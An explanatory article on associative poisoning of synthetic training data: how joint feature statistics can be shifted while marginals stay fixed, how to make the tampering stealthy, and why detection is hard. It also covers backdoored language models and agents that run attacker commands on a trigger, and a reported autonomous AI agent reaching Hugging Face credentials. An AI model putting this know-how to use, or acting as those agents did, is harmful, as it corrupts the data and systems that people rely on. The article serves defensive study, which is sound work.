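# Detecting subtle statistical manipulation in synthetic training data

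## Synthetic training data and how it can be tampered with

Synthetic data consists of records produced by a program or model, called the generator. Developers use these records in place of records collected from the world, or alongside them. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) adds to this definition that the generator is built to solve a particular data science task. This matters for testing because a dataset can serve one task well and mislead in another.

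Three hypothetical datasets illustrate the range of synthetic data. In the first, a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients, with one row per patient and one column per feature (a recorded property such as age, smoking or diagnosis). Privacy rules stop the hospital from giving the table to outside researchers, so it trains a generator on the table and shares the generator's output. Training adjusts the generator's parameters until they hold a compressed representation of the probability distribution behind the records. The generator's owner can then sample new datasets from it repeatedly, as *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes. The synthetic data should preserve the share of smokers and the link between smoking and coughing, but no row is meant to describe a real patient.

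The second dataset consists of images. A maker of driving software has few photographs of pedestrians in snow, so it uses an image generator to produce 50,000 labeled street scenes. The third consists of written answers. A company sends a long list of customer questions to a large language model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, on the replies.

Developers use synthetic data mostly for practical reasons. *Generative Models for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists scarce data, the cost of labelling, privacy, the protection of proprietary data and the need for rare cases, among others. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) likewise links the value of synthetic data to a reduced need to collect large, sensitive or proprietary real datasets. Synthetic data is now routine in language model development. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports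 synthetic text in almost all stages, from pre-training (the first, broad stage of learning from text) to later fine-tuning for particular behaviour.

### Features and how they go together

Suppose the hospital's table contains these counts for two yes/no features.

| | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Non-smoker | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

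The marginal distribution of a feature is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring all other features. The table shows it in the totals: 30% of patients smoke and 20% have a cough. The joint distribution is how often each combination of values occurs, shown in the four inner cells, such as the 12% who smoke and have a cough. Many joint distributions fit the same marginals. With 300 smokers and 200 coughing patients, the number who do both could be anything from 0 to 200.

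Two features are independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other. If smoking and coughing were independent here, 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of patients would do both, which is 60 patients. The table has 120. This departure from independence is called an association. In this table, 40% of smokers cough, compared with about 11% of non-smokers.

Correlation measures association on a scale from -1 to 1. For two yes/no features it equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, one of two measures that Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, use for pairs of features. Write P₁₁ for the share of records with both features, P₀₀ for the share with neither, and P₁₀ and P₀₁ for the shares with only the first or only the second. The coefficient is

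(P₀₀ × P₁₁ − P₁₀ × P₀₁) / √(product of the four marginal shares).

For the hospital this gives (0.62 × 0.12 − 0.18 × 0.08) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.33.

Mutual information, their other measure, compares every cell with the value expected if the features were independent. Each combination of values contributes its joint share multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share divided by the product of the two marginal shares, and mutual information is the sum of these contributions. For the hospital's table, it is about 0.05. Its scale is less intuitive than correlation's, and it has no sign, so it does not distinguish a positive link from a negative one. Its advantage is that it is zero only when the features are independent. Mohus and colleagues prove that for two yes/no features, one measure is zero exactly when the other is. This does not always hold for numerical features.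 If a disease mostly strikes the very young and the very old, age and disease may have a correlation near zero while their mutual information is well above zero.

The same arithmetic applies to the other two datasets once someone chooses which features to count. In the street scenes, the features might be snow and pedestrians. In the written answers, they might be whether a customer asks about price and whether the reply recommends a particular product. These features are not already labeled in images and text, so a person or a classifier has to label them first.

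### Poisoning, backdoors and sanitisation

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack by an adversary who controls part of the training data. A simple form is label flipping, such as marking some sick patients as healthy. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases may not, and Vassilev and colleagues call this targeted kind "notoriously challenging to defend against".

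A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a driving model might misread stop signs only when they have a yellow sticker on them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) trained language models of three sizes from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the pre-training text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The agents behaved normally on clean inputs, so a test without the trigger would have missed the backdoor.

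A backdoor is an association between a trigger and a behaviour, and how a model learns that association depends on the rest of its training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples of cheating that always came with a particular instruction. Models trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the rate before training. When the examples made up only 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%. They attribute this to the clean examples lacking the instruction, which leads the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction rather than the task. A dataset can therefore pass a test on its own and still cause harm when a developer mixes it with other data.

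Data sanitisation is the removal of suspicious records before training. It might discard the record of a patient aged 212, or an image whose label disagrees with those of similar images. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that checks each record in turn and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Such methods rely on the assumption that poisoned records typically look different from the rest. That assumption may not hold for associative poisoning, which changes the relationships between features but leaves their marginal distributions intact, because every altered record may look ordinary.

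### Where tampering can enter

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, describe three parties in the pipeline for a shared table. A data owner, such as the hospital, holds the real records. A provider may run the generator for the owner. A receiver gets only the synthetic output. The owner, the provider or an intruder in either party's systems can tamper before, during or after generation. With model-written text, an attacker can also tamper with the instructions given to the teacher.

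The source data is the easiest of these to reach, since an attacker only needs to add or change some of the records the generator learns from. Mohus and colleagues say an attacker could contribute to a crowdsourced collection, publish a tainted dataset as open source, or use insider access. At the hospital, a clerk who can edit records would have enough access. An attacker may not need to break into anything to tamper with data scraped from the web. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and replace their content. With AI agents, an attacker can also tamper with the places where developers record the agents at work. *Malice in Agentland*, a conference paper from May 2026, treats this as a separate threat from direct poisoning of the fine-tuning data. A small amount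 of poisoned data can be enough. Mohus and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues indicating that roughly 250 documents can alter a language model's behaviour, whatever the size of the model or dataset.

Tampering with the generator requires more access, because the attacker must control its training code, settings or finished parameters. The provider has this control by contract. Mohus and colleagues describe an image attack in which the training pairs had red traffic lights as inputs and green ones as outputs, so the generator learned to turn red lights green. In the street-scene dataset, that would break the link between a light's colour and what the cars beneath it are doing. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) treats backdoored image generators as a threat to synthetic data pipelines in particular. A developer can also inherit a backdoor by building on someone else's pre-trained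 model, since Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors survive further fine-tuning.

An attacker who wants to change the released dataset needs write access to the finished file, whether at the provider, on a public host or in transit. They do not need to know anything about the generator. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that the publisher computes from the file and the receiver computes again after downloading. If the two match, the file was not changed after publication, but it may have been tampered with earlier.

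An attacker with access to the teacher's instructions can edit the prompt that accompanies every question, or influence the list of questions. This may be more useful to the attacker than poisoning the teacher. Liang and colleagues poisoned teacher models by standard methods and then had them answer ordinary questions. Poisoned content appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the answers, because so few of the questions (between 0.00% and 0.24% in the question sets they examined) touched the poisoned topic. An attack that they designed to spread through synthetic text did far better, so a low rate is not guaranteed. Someone who controls the instructions avoids this limit, because one added line can influence every answer without changing the teacher's parameters. The generated text may then carry a hidden preference even though no single answer looks wrong.

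The damage such access permits is clearest for tables. Liu and colleagues attacked three public datasets, using three kinds of generator, and measured how well classifiers trained on the synthetic output performed on real data. Flipping 10% of the labels in the source data lowered a neural network's accuracy by about 3% on average, and flipping 50% lowered it by 44%. Their attacks after generation were blunter, such as doubling every number. They designed all the attacks to push the synthetic distribution as far as possible from the real one, which leaves large traces for anyone who has the real data. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would make more restrained changes, so these results provide little evidence about how visible those changes would be.

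Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies (NSA, 2025) lists the data supply chain as one of three significant areas of data security risk in AI, alongside maliciously modified data and data drift. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft's security researchers in November 2026, warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Dataset hosts are targets too. According to the Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026), an autonomous AI agent reached internal credentials at Hugging Face, a large public host of models and datasets, by exploiting flaws in its dataset pipeline. This was an infrastructure breach rather than a case of data poisoning.

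### Manipulation, generator error and real associations

When a tester finds a surprising association in synthetic data, someone may have put it there deliberately, the generator may have produced it by mistake, or it may also exist in the real world.

A generator can introduce errors without an attacker. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that synthetic data in an unsuitable setting can lead to biased models and misleading conclusions. A generator that trained too briefly might reproduce the hospital's marginals fairly well but halve the link between smoking and coughing. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of weakness by cutting training from 100 passes over the data to 10, or by substituting an overly simple model. Both changes caused only modest losses, which they suggest makes such faults harder to detect. They classed these settings as attacks because a malicious provider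 could choose them, but a provider trying to save money could choose the same settings and would produce the same data. An investigator would need evidence from outside the records to distinguish the two cases, such as logs, configurations and a record of who changed what.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real association as planted or accidental. Suppose the synthetic patient table links kidney disease to admission on a Tuesday. If the hospital runs its dialysis clinic on Tuesdays, the generator has correctly reproduced a real pattern, and removing the link makes the data worse. Now suppose the table links a new drug to quick recovery, but the hospital's own records contain no such link. This association is false, even though it looks more plausible than the Tuesday one. Plausibility is therefore a poor guide to whether an association is real.

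The tester therefore asks specifically whether the dependencies in this dataset are the ones it should have. This question covers missing associations as well as present ones, and the tester can answer it without knowing whether malice or carelessness was the cause. But answering it requires knowing which dependencies the data should contain. In the arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe, the receiver cannot see the real records, and so cannot reliably audit the synthetic ones. A researcher who counts 120 smokers with a cough in the hospital's synthetic table cannot tell, from that table alone, whether the right number was 60.

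## How an association can be changed while every single feature looks the same

A model can learn a false link between two features from a manipulated dataset even when every feature appears exactly as often as before. The smallest example has 1,000 records and two yes/no features, A and B. Half the records have A, half have B, and the features are independent, so each of the four combinations has 250 records. Someone then changes 50 of the records that have only A so that they have both features, and 50 of the records that have only B so that they have neither.

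| | B | No B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.50 |
| No A | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

B is added to 50 records that had only A and removed from 50 that had only B. Each feature still appears in 500 records, so a chart of either one would be identical before and after.

The relationship between the features has changed. Before, half of the records with A also had B. Now 60% of them do, compared with 40% of the records without A. The correlation rises from 0 to (0.30 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.20) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, and mutual information rises from 0 to about 0.02. The manipulation altered 100 records, a tenth of the data, which is the minimum needed to turn the first table into the second. Each altered record ends up in a combination that makes up 30% of the dataset, so none looks odd.

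### The general rule

Mohus and colleagues, who named this kind of tampering associative poisoning, describe it with a single number, ε (epsilon), the share of the data that moves out of each mixed cell. The four cells become

P₁₁ + ε, P₀₀ + ε, P₁₀ − ε, P₀₁ − ε.

The share of records with the first feature is P₁₁ + P₁₀. One term gains ε and the other loses ε, so the sum stays the same. The other three marginal shares are unchanged for the same reason.

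The effect on correlation follows from the formula for the Matthews coefficient. Its numerator becomes (P₀₀ + ε)(P₁₁ + ε) − (P₁₀ − ε)(P₀₁ − ε). When this is multiplied out, the ε² terms cancel, and what remains is the old numerator plus ε times the sum of the four cells. That sum is 1. The denominator contains only marginal shares, which have not moved. So

new correlation = old correlation + ε / √(product of the four marginal shares).

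Correlation is therefore linear in ε, so doubling the shift doubles the change in correlation. It also takes fewer altered records to link rare features than common ones. If A and B each occurred in 5% of records instead of half, the denominator would be 0.0475 instead of 0.25, and an attacker could produce the same correlation of 0.2 by altering about 2% of the records instead of 10%. The share of records with both features would rise nearly fivefold, from 0.25% to 1.2%, but few people would look at such a small cell.

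A negative ε moves data the other way, from the matching cells to the mixed ones, and can erase an association that belongs in the data. Mohus and colleagues prove that ε = P₀₁P₁₀ − P₀₀P₁₁ makes two yes/no features exactly independent. For the hospital's smoking and coughing table, ε is 0.08 × 0.18 − 0.62 × 0.12, or −0.06. The number of smokers with a cough falls from 120 to 60, while the table still contains 300 smokers and 200 coughing patients. A researcher who received this table would conclude that smoking is unrelated to coughing.

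The marginals limit the shift because no cell can fall below zero. The hospital has 80 non-smokers who cough, so the largest positive ε is 0.08, and the correlation cannot exceed about 0.76.

Near independence, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the shift, so doubling ε in the A and B example raises it from 0.02 to 0.08. If the features start out negatively associated, a positive shift first lowers mutual information to zero and then raises it again, while the correlation rises throughout. Mohus and colleagues saw this pattern in their own training data. Anyone who tracks mutual information alone can therefore miss a change in the association. For example, if the matching cells held 0.20 each and the mixed cells 0.30 each, swapping these values would change the correlation from −0.2 to 0.2 but leave mutual information unchanged.

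The rule also simplifies the tester's job. Once the two marginals are fixed, any one cell of a two-by-two table determines the other three. If a tester knows what share of records should have both features, the difference between that share and the observed share is ε.

### Exchanging values between records

Another way to reach the same table is to take one record that has only A and one that has only B, and exchange their values for B. The first record then has both features and the second has neither. Fifty such exchanges produce the A and B table above.

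Statisticians have long used data swapping to protect the privacy of people in published data. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) describes it as selecting some records at random and exchanging their values for certain variables while leaving the other variables unchanged. National statistical offices in several countries use it. An unexpectedly weak association in official data may therefore result from a privacy measure, and a tester should check the documentation before suspecting manipulation.

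In *Conditions for swappability of records in a microdata set*, Takemura and Hara (2006) prove a result that is useful for detection. If exchanging values between two records changes the data at all, it must alter at least one table of two features. In their example, one record is a male nurse of 55 in Tokyo and the other is a female police officer of 50 in Osaka. If the two exchange occupations, the counts for each single feature stay the same, but the police officer is now 55, so the table of age against occupation changes. Exchanging age as well restores that table but changes the table of age against sex, because the man is now 50.

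So a single exchange that changes no one-feature count must change some two-feature count. That change is tiny, however, and sampling noise will hide it unless there are many exchanges in the same direction. The proof also covers only exchanges between two records. Takemura and Hara give an example in which exchanges among more than two records keep every two-feature count fixed, so these counts cannot reveal every possible manipulation.

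The natural way to attack numerical features is to exchange values between records. Suppose a patient of 40 has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a patient of 60 has one of 120. After their readings are exchanged, the older patient has the higher one. The dataset still contains the same ages and readings, so each feature's average, spread and histogram are unchanged. Only the covariance, the numerator of the ordinary correlation coefficient, has changed. Mohus and colleagues show that it changes by (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)(Yⱼ − Yᵢ) / n, where X and Y are the two features, i and j the two records and n the number of records. In this example, the change is (−20 × −20) / n, or 400 / n. Each exchange of this kind raises the correlation, which reaches its maximum when the highest reading belongs to the oldest patient, the second highest to the second oldest, and so on.

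There is no equivalent rule for mutual information. Mohus and colleagues prove that the same exchange can raise it in one dataset and lower it in another, depending on how the rest of the data is distributed. Someone testing numerical data therefore cannot assume that the two measures will change in the same direction.

They also extend the theory to several yes/no features at once. In outline, the method changes each pair only among records that agree on all the other features under consideration. This preserves every marginal and every other pair table, so changing the association between A and B does not alter the tables of A and C or B and C. With "yes" relabelled as "no" for some features, the same method can make some pairs occur together more often and others less often. They did not test this extension, because the groups of agreeing records become too small. In a table of 1,000 records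 with ten yes/no features, the eight features outside the chosen pair form 256 combinations, which leaves about four records in each.

### What image generators learned from poisoned data

The mathematics so far concerns the training file. If the attacker tampers with source data instead, the generator still has to learn the altered association and reproduce it. Mohus and colleagues tested this with two image generators. Diffusion-GAN, a generative adversarial network, learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. DDPM-IP, a diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. The training data came from CelebA, which contains celebrity faces labeled with traits, and Recipe1M, which contains food photographs and recipes. All images were reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

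For each setting, the researchers trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, with different random seeds. To poison the data, they replaced some images that had only one of two chosen features with images that had both or neither. Training each model took four to eight days on one graphics processor. They then used automatic classifiers to label the features in the generated images, and checked whether the clean and poisoned models differed using a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups of measurements.

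| Pair of features | Generator | Mean correlation, clean models | Mean correlation, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open / wearing lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones / male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Mouth slightly open / wearing lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones / male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil / eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
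| Vanilla extract / baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes were in the intended direction and statistically significant. DDPM-IP does not appear with the food images because its training on them was unstable. The changes varied greatly in size. Lipstick and open mouths became strongly linked in Diffusion-GAN's output, but the change for olive oil and eggs was 0.026, which would hardly matter to anyone using the images. The poisoning only weakened that pair's original negative association.

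Generators also weakened the associations they learned, whether or not the data was poisoned. In the clean CelebA training images, high cheekbones and being labeled male have a correlation of −0.25. In images from the clean models, the correlations were −0.135 and −0.063. Mohus and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the generators, whose training rewards realistic images more than exact statistics, and partly to classifier errors, which weaken the measured associations. An association can therefore be weaker in generated images than in the source images without any attack.

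Their example of the largest possible change, for high cheekbones and male, replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. By the formula above, that would push the training correlation above 0.9. But the replacements came from a held-out set of about 40,500 images. If 13% of those showed both features, as in the training set, only about 5,300 were available for the 35,085 replacements that needed both. They acknowledge that the held-out set limits how many images they can replace without duplicates. Either the main experiments changed far fewer images than this example, or they reused images, which a routine search for duplicates would catch.

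### How much of the data an attacker needs

A second experiment varied the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, from 0% to 30% in steps of 5 percentage points. It used Diffusion-GAN and the lipstick and open-mouth pair, again with ten models at each step, measured after less training than in the main runs. The induced association grew fairly steadily with the attacker's share. The difference from the clean models was not significant at 5% control (p = 0.16, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if poisoning had no effect), but it was significant at 10% (p = 0.04) and clear at 20% (p = 0.002).

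These results don't establish 10% as a safe limit. With ten models on each side, a small effect can easily miss significance, and the 5% result is in the same direction as the others. The threshold was also measured for only one generator and one pair of features. The formula predicts that a smaller share would be enough for rarer features, provided the generator reproduces them at all. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can also alter less than 10% of it, since some of their records can stay as they are.

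The results for numerical features are mixed. Mohus and colleagues used the average amounts of red, green and blue in each CelebA image and tried to strengthen or weaken the link between each pair of colours. With Diffusion-GAN, only one of six attempts, weakening the link between red and green, had a significant effect on both correlation and mutual information. The colours were already strongly correlated, because a bright image has more of all three, which left little room to strengthen the links. With DDPM-IP, both attempts to weaken a link succeeded, but the one attempt to strengthen a link, between green and blue, significantly weakened it. These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the proofs do. An attacker can rearrange numerical values at will in the training file, but cannot count on a generator to reproduce the change.

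### How well hidden the manipulation was

Mohus and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because the frequencies of the targeted features stay the same, the images look normal, and the image-quality scores are nearly identical. The frequencies in the training file stay the same as a matter of arithmetic, but the claim that they also stay the same in the generated images is empirical, and the evidence for it is weaker than it seems.

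The yes/no features did not differ significantly in frequency between clean and poisoned models, but the models varied so much that the test could have missed a sizeable difference. Among the 20 Diffusion-GAN models in the cheekbones experiment, the share of generated faces that the classifier labeled as having high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that comparing ten models with ten others would reliably detect only shifts of about 15 percentage points or more. The typical share was around 21%, compared with 45% in the training images. Anyone comparing the generated faces with the training labels would have seen this large gap even if the data were clean.

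Part of this variation may come from the classifier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on CelebA and used the same classifier to compare how often each trait appeared in real and generated faces. The frequency of traits that are plainly present or absent, such as eyeglasses, shifted by as little as 0.7 percentage points on average, while that of traits on a spectrum shifted by at least 3.3 points. Many faces fall close to the classifier's dividing line for traits on a spectrum, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. High cheekbones, a slightly open mouth and lipstick belong to this group, so "male" is the only one of the four face traits in the poisoning experiments that a classifier can label fairly consistently.

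The quality score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower value means the sets are more alike. Mohus and colleagues write that clean and poisoned models converge to nearly identical scores, but in their own significance tests the scores differed significantly in three of the six yes/no experiments, all with Diffusion-GAN. The poisoned models scored worse in both face experiments and better in the vanilla and baking soda experiment.

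They answer that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison, so a difference this small would not arouse suspicion. That is fair for someone who receives one dataset from a stranger, but not for a company that keeps last year's generator or trains the same generator on data from two suppliers. Their use of the score is also limited because they compared each generator's images with its own training set. Poisoned output was therefore measured against poisoned data, and a good score means that the generator learned its data well, including the planted association. They mention comparing the images with a small trusted dataset instead, but consider it unrealistic to assume that one exists. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that generators with similar quality scores could differ considerably in how faithfully they kept the frequencies of individual traits.

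For numerical features, the manipulation did not always preserve even the averages. When Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between green and blue with DDPM-IP, the averages of both colours rose significantly. Their implementation replaced each image with the closest match it could find rather than exchanging values exactly, which preserves the averages only approximately.

Replacing whole records also affects features the attacker is not targeting. Suppose a third feature, C, occurs in 60% of the records in the matching cells of the A and B example and 40% of those in the mixed cells, so that it occurs in half the data overall. If the attacker replaces whole records to create the correlation of 0.2, C rises to 52%, because the added records contain it more often than the removed ones. Exchanging single values would not change C's total but could disturb its association with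 B. An attacker can avoid both traces by choosing only records that have the same value of C, but each additional feature makes suitable records harder to find. Mohus and colleagues tested the frequencies of only the two targeted features, so their results do not show that every other feature in the generated images kept its usual frequency.

### Defences, tables and text

Mohus and colleagues argue that existing defences are poorly suited to this attack, but they did not test any. Their reasoning is plausible. Backdoor detection methods look for a trigger or for unusual activity inside the model, whereas associative poisoning has no trigger and spreads its effect over many records. Filters for unusual records face a similar difficulty. Still, a defence can work for reasons its designers did not foresee, and one might detect the traces described above, such as repeated images or shifts in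 a third feature. The countermeasure they propose, which looks for feature pairs with extreme associations, is also untested, and it is hard to reconcile with their assumption that joint statistics would take too much computation for a victim to check.

They did not try the attack on tables or text either, and list both as future work. Liu and colleagues did attack tables, but with changes meant to distort the data as much as possible. Flipping 10% of the labels in the source data raised the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to about five times its clean value on average. In the hospital's table, random flipping would be much easier to see than exchanges because it changes the total number of coughs. Reversing the cough entry for a random 10% of the 1,000 patients would remove about 20 coughs and add about 80, raising the total from 200 to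 about 260. Fifty exchanges between pairs of patients would alter the same number of records but leave the total at 200.

The arithmetic of ε applies to any table of yes/no features. It is still unknown how faithfully a generator for tables would reproduce a planted association of moderate size. It might do so better than an image generator, because the features are explicit columns that can be read without a classifier. Text has no such columns and is less like the data in the experiments. If the attacker edits the finished synthetic file instead of the source data, the altered counts reach the receiver unchanged, because no generator has to reproduce them.

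## Deciding what the data should look like

Suppose two hospitals each release a synthetic table of 1,000 patients, with 300 smokers, 200 patients with a cough and 60 patients in both groups. At one hospital, smoking and coughing are unrelated. At the other, 120 patients should be in both groups, but someone has cut the number to 60 by swapping values between records. Any test that uses only these counts must treat both tables alike, so a test that catches 80% of such attacks also raises a false alarm on 80% of such honest tables. Collecting more records or choosing a better statistic doesn't change this. Careless tampering may leave other traces, such as duplicate records, but the association itself looks the same in both cases, so the tester has to know something about the patients that isn't in the table.

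### Why a planted feature looks like a natural one

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about image classifiers. Many backdoor defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics. In robust statistics, an adversary chooses some of the data, but the rest comes from a distribution whose general shape the statistician knows, and the mathematical guarantees depend on that knowledge. No one has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so without further assumptions a trigger is just another feature of the data.

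They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels as "cat". A classifier trained on this data leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, even though the altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labeled. The second example is also a backdoor by most definitions, although nobody planted it. They left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a classifier answer "tennis ball".

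The same ambiguity can cause false alarms. A main concern in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is that a detector may mistake a clean model's natural weaknesses for signs of an attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must depend on an assumption about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state it. They find four such assumptions in existing defences.

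| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside a trained network | An attacker who knows of the defence can design examples that stay mixed with the clean ones |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | A hat is large but looks natural |
| Poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones | Some attacks keep the correct labels, so the poisoned examples are compatible with the clean ones |
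| Features too common for the attacker to imitate are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only small attacks |

### Assuming that the planted feature is the strongest

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly k of its training examples had that feature. The strength at k is

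s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such example. The assumption compares the trigger with other features that occur equally often. Its justification is that a backdoor only works if the poisoned examples change the model a great deal. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

To apply this, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers per experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures. By comparing the classifiers, they estimated how much each picture affected the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another's predictions, as pictures with a common trigger should, and removed the tenth of the data that appeared in such groups most often. Training the classifiers for one experiment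 took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

The table gives results for eight attacks. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a random poisoned picture above a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns give accuracy on pictures that contain the trigger.

| Labels of poisoned pictures | Share poisoned | Detection score | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy after removal |
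|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 94% | 20% | 85% |
| Wrong | 5% | 92% | 13% | 83% |
| Wrong, different trigger | 1.5% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| Wrong, different trigger | 5% | 80% | 11% | 84% |
| Correct, picture also distorted | 1.5% | 93% | 76% | 84% |
| Correct, picture also distorted | 5% | 93% | 42% | 85% |
| Correct | 5% | 91% | 72% | 84% |
| Correct | 10% | 96% | 52% | 85% |

The removal worked in every case and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones, did slightly better on the first six attacks but worse on the last two, where it scored 82% and 71%.

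The second attack in the table defeated the method at first. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training on random subsets of 30% of the data. But they found the cause by looking at pictures they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender could not do.

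This method doesn't suit a weak association spread over many records. In the earlier example, the manipulation added 50 records with both features A and B to the 250 already there. One more such record would barely change a model, which is what made the second attack hard to detect. The 50 added records also look like the other 250, so there is no separate group of poisoned records to remove. If the attacker has erased an association, as at the second hospital, no group of records carries a planted feature.

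The justification also fails, because it assumes the attacker wants a trigger that controls the model. Someone who wants researchers to find no link between smoking and coughing doesn't need the strongest feature in the table. Khaddaj and colleagues tested only attacks with triggers, so no one has measured how their method would perform against this kind of attack. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that some harmless associations may be stronger than a planted one. They expect defences that examine only the training set to fail, unless the defender makes strong assumptions about which relationships are legitimate.

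### Replies since 2023

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, formalize detection as deciding whether a dataset is clean or whether a share of it comes from some other distribution. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible records, no detector can do better than random guessing against every attack, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly.

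When the number of possible records is finite, the dataset size a detector needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. For an error rate of 10%, the lower bound is in the tens of records for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, 100,000 for a table of heart disease patients, and a billion for Adult, a census table with about 49,000 rows. The calculation even assumes that poisoned and clean records hardly overlap, which should make the poison easier to find.

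So knowing what clean data looks like isn't enough to detect every possible change. The tester also has to narrow the question, for example to a table of two yes/no features, which has only four possible records. Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible for small tables like this one. By their formula, about 3,500 records would be enough to guarantee an error rate below 10% for the A and B manipulation, if the tester knew the correct table. They also point out that researchers almost always evaluate backdoor defences only on poisoned models, and so don't report how often the defences flag clean ones.

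A more recent result is more hopeful for defenders, but it assumes that someone has already labeled which inputs set off the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that sets it off. The defender does this by repeating the attacker's training, which requires full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

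### Where to find a reference

A tester therefore needs reference data, meaning data or statistics that they trust for a stated reason. The reason should include where the reference came from, because a reference can only reveal tampering that happened after it and the suspect data split from any source they share. If a clerk altered the hospital's records last year, everything derived from those records since then contains the alteration, including any reference data.

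The hospital can hold back 200 of its 1,000 patient records when training the generator, then compare them with the synthetic table. These records are the most direct reference because they cover every recorded feature and come from the right population. Comparing them can reveal a faulty generator, a dishonest provider or changes to the finished file. However, the generator has less data to learn from, and privacy rules may allow only the hospital to run the comparison. The small sample also limits precision. About 24 of the 200 patients should be smokers with a cough, but chance alone would move that number by about five in either direction.

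This check fails if the clerk altered the records before the hospital set any aside. Both the held-back patients and the synthetic ones would then have too few smokers with a cough, so the two sets would agree. Pichler and colleagues assume that the defender has extra clean samples that the attacker cannot reach. A random split of a tainted table does not provide such samples, but an old backup, the paper charts for a random sample of patients or the laboratory's own database might.

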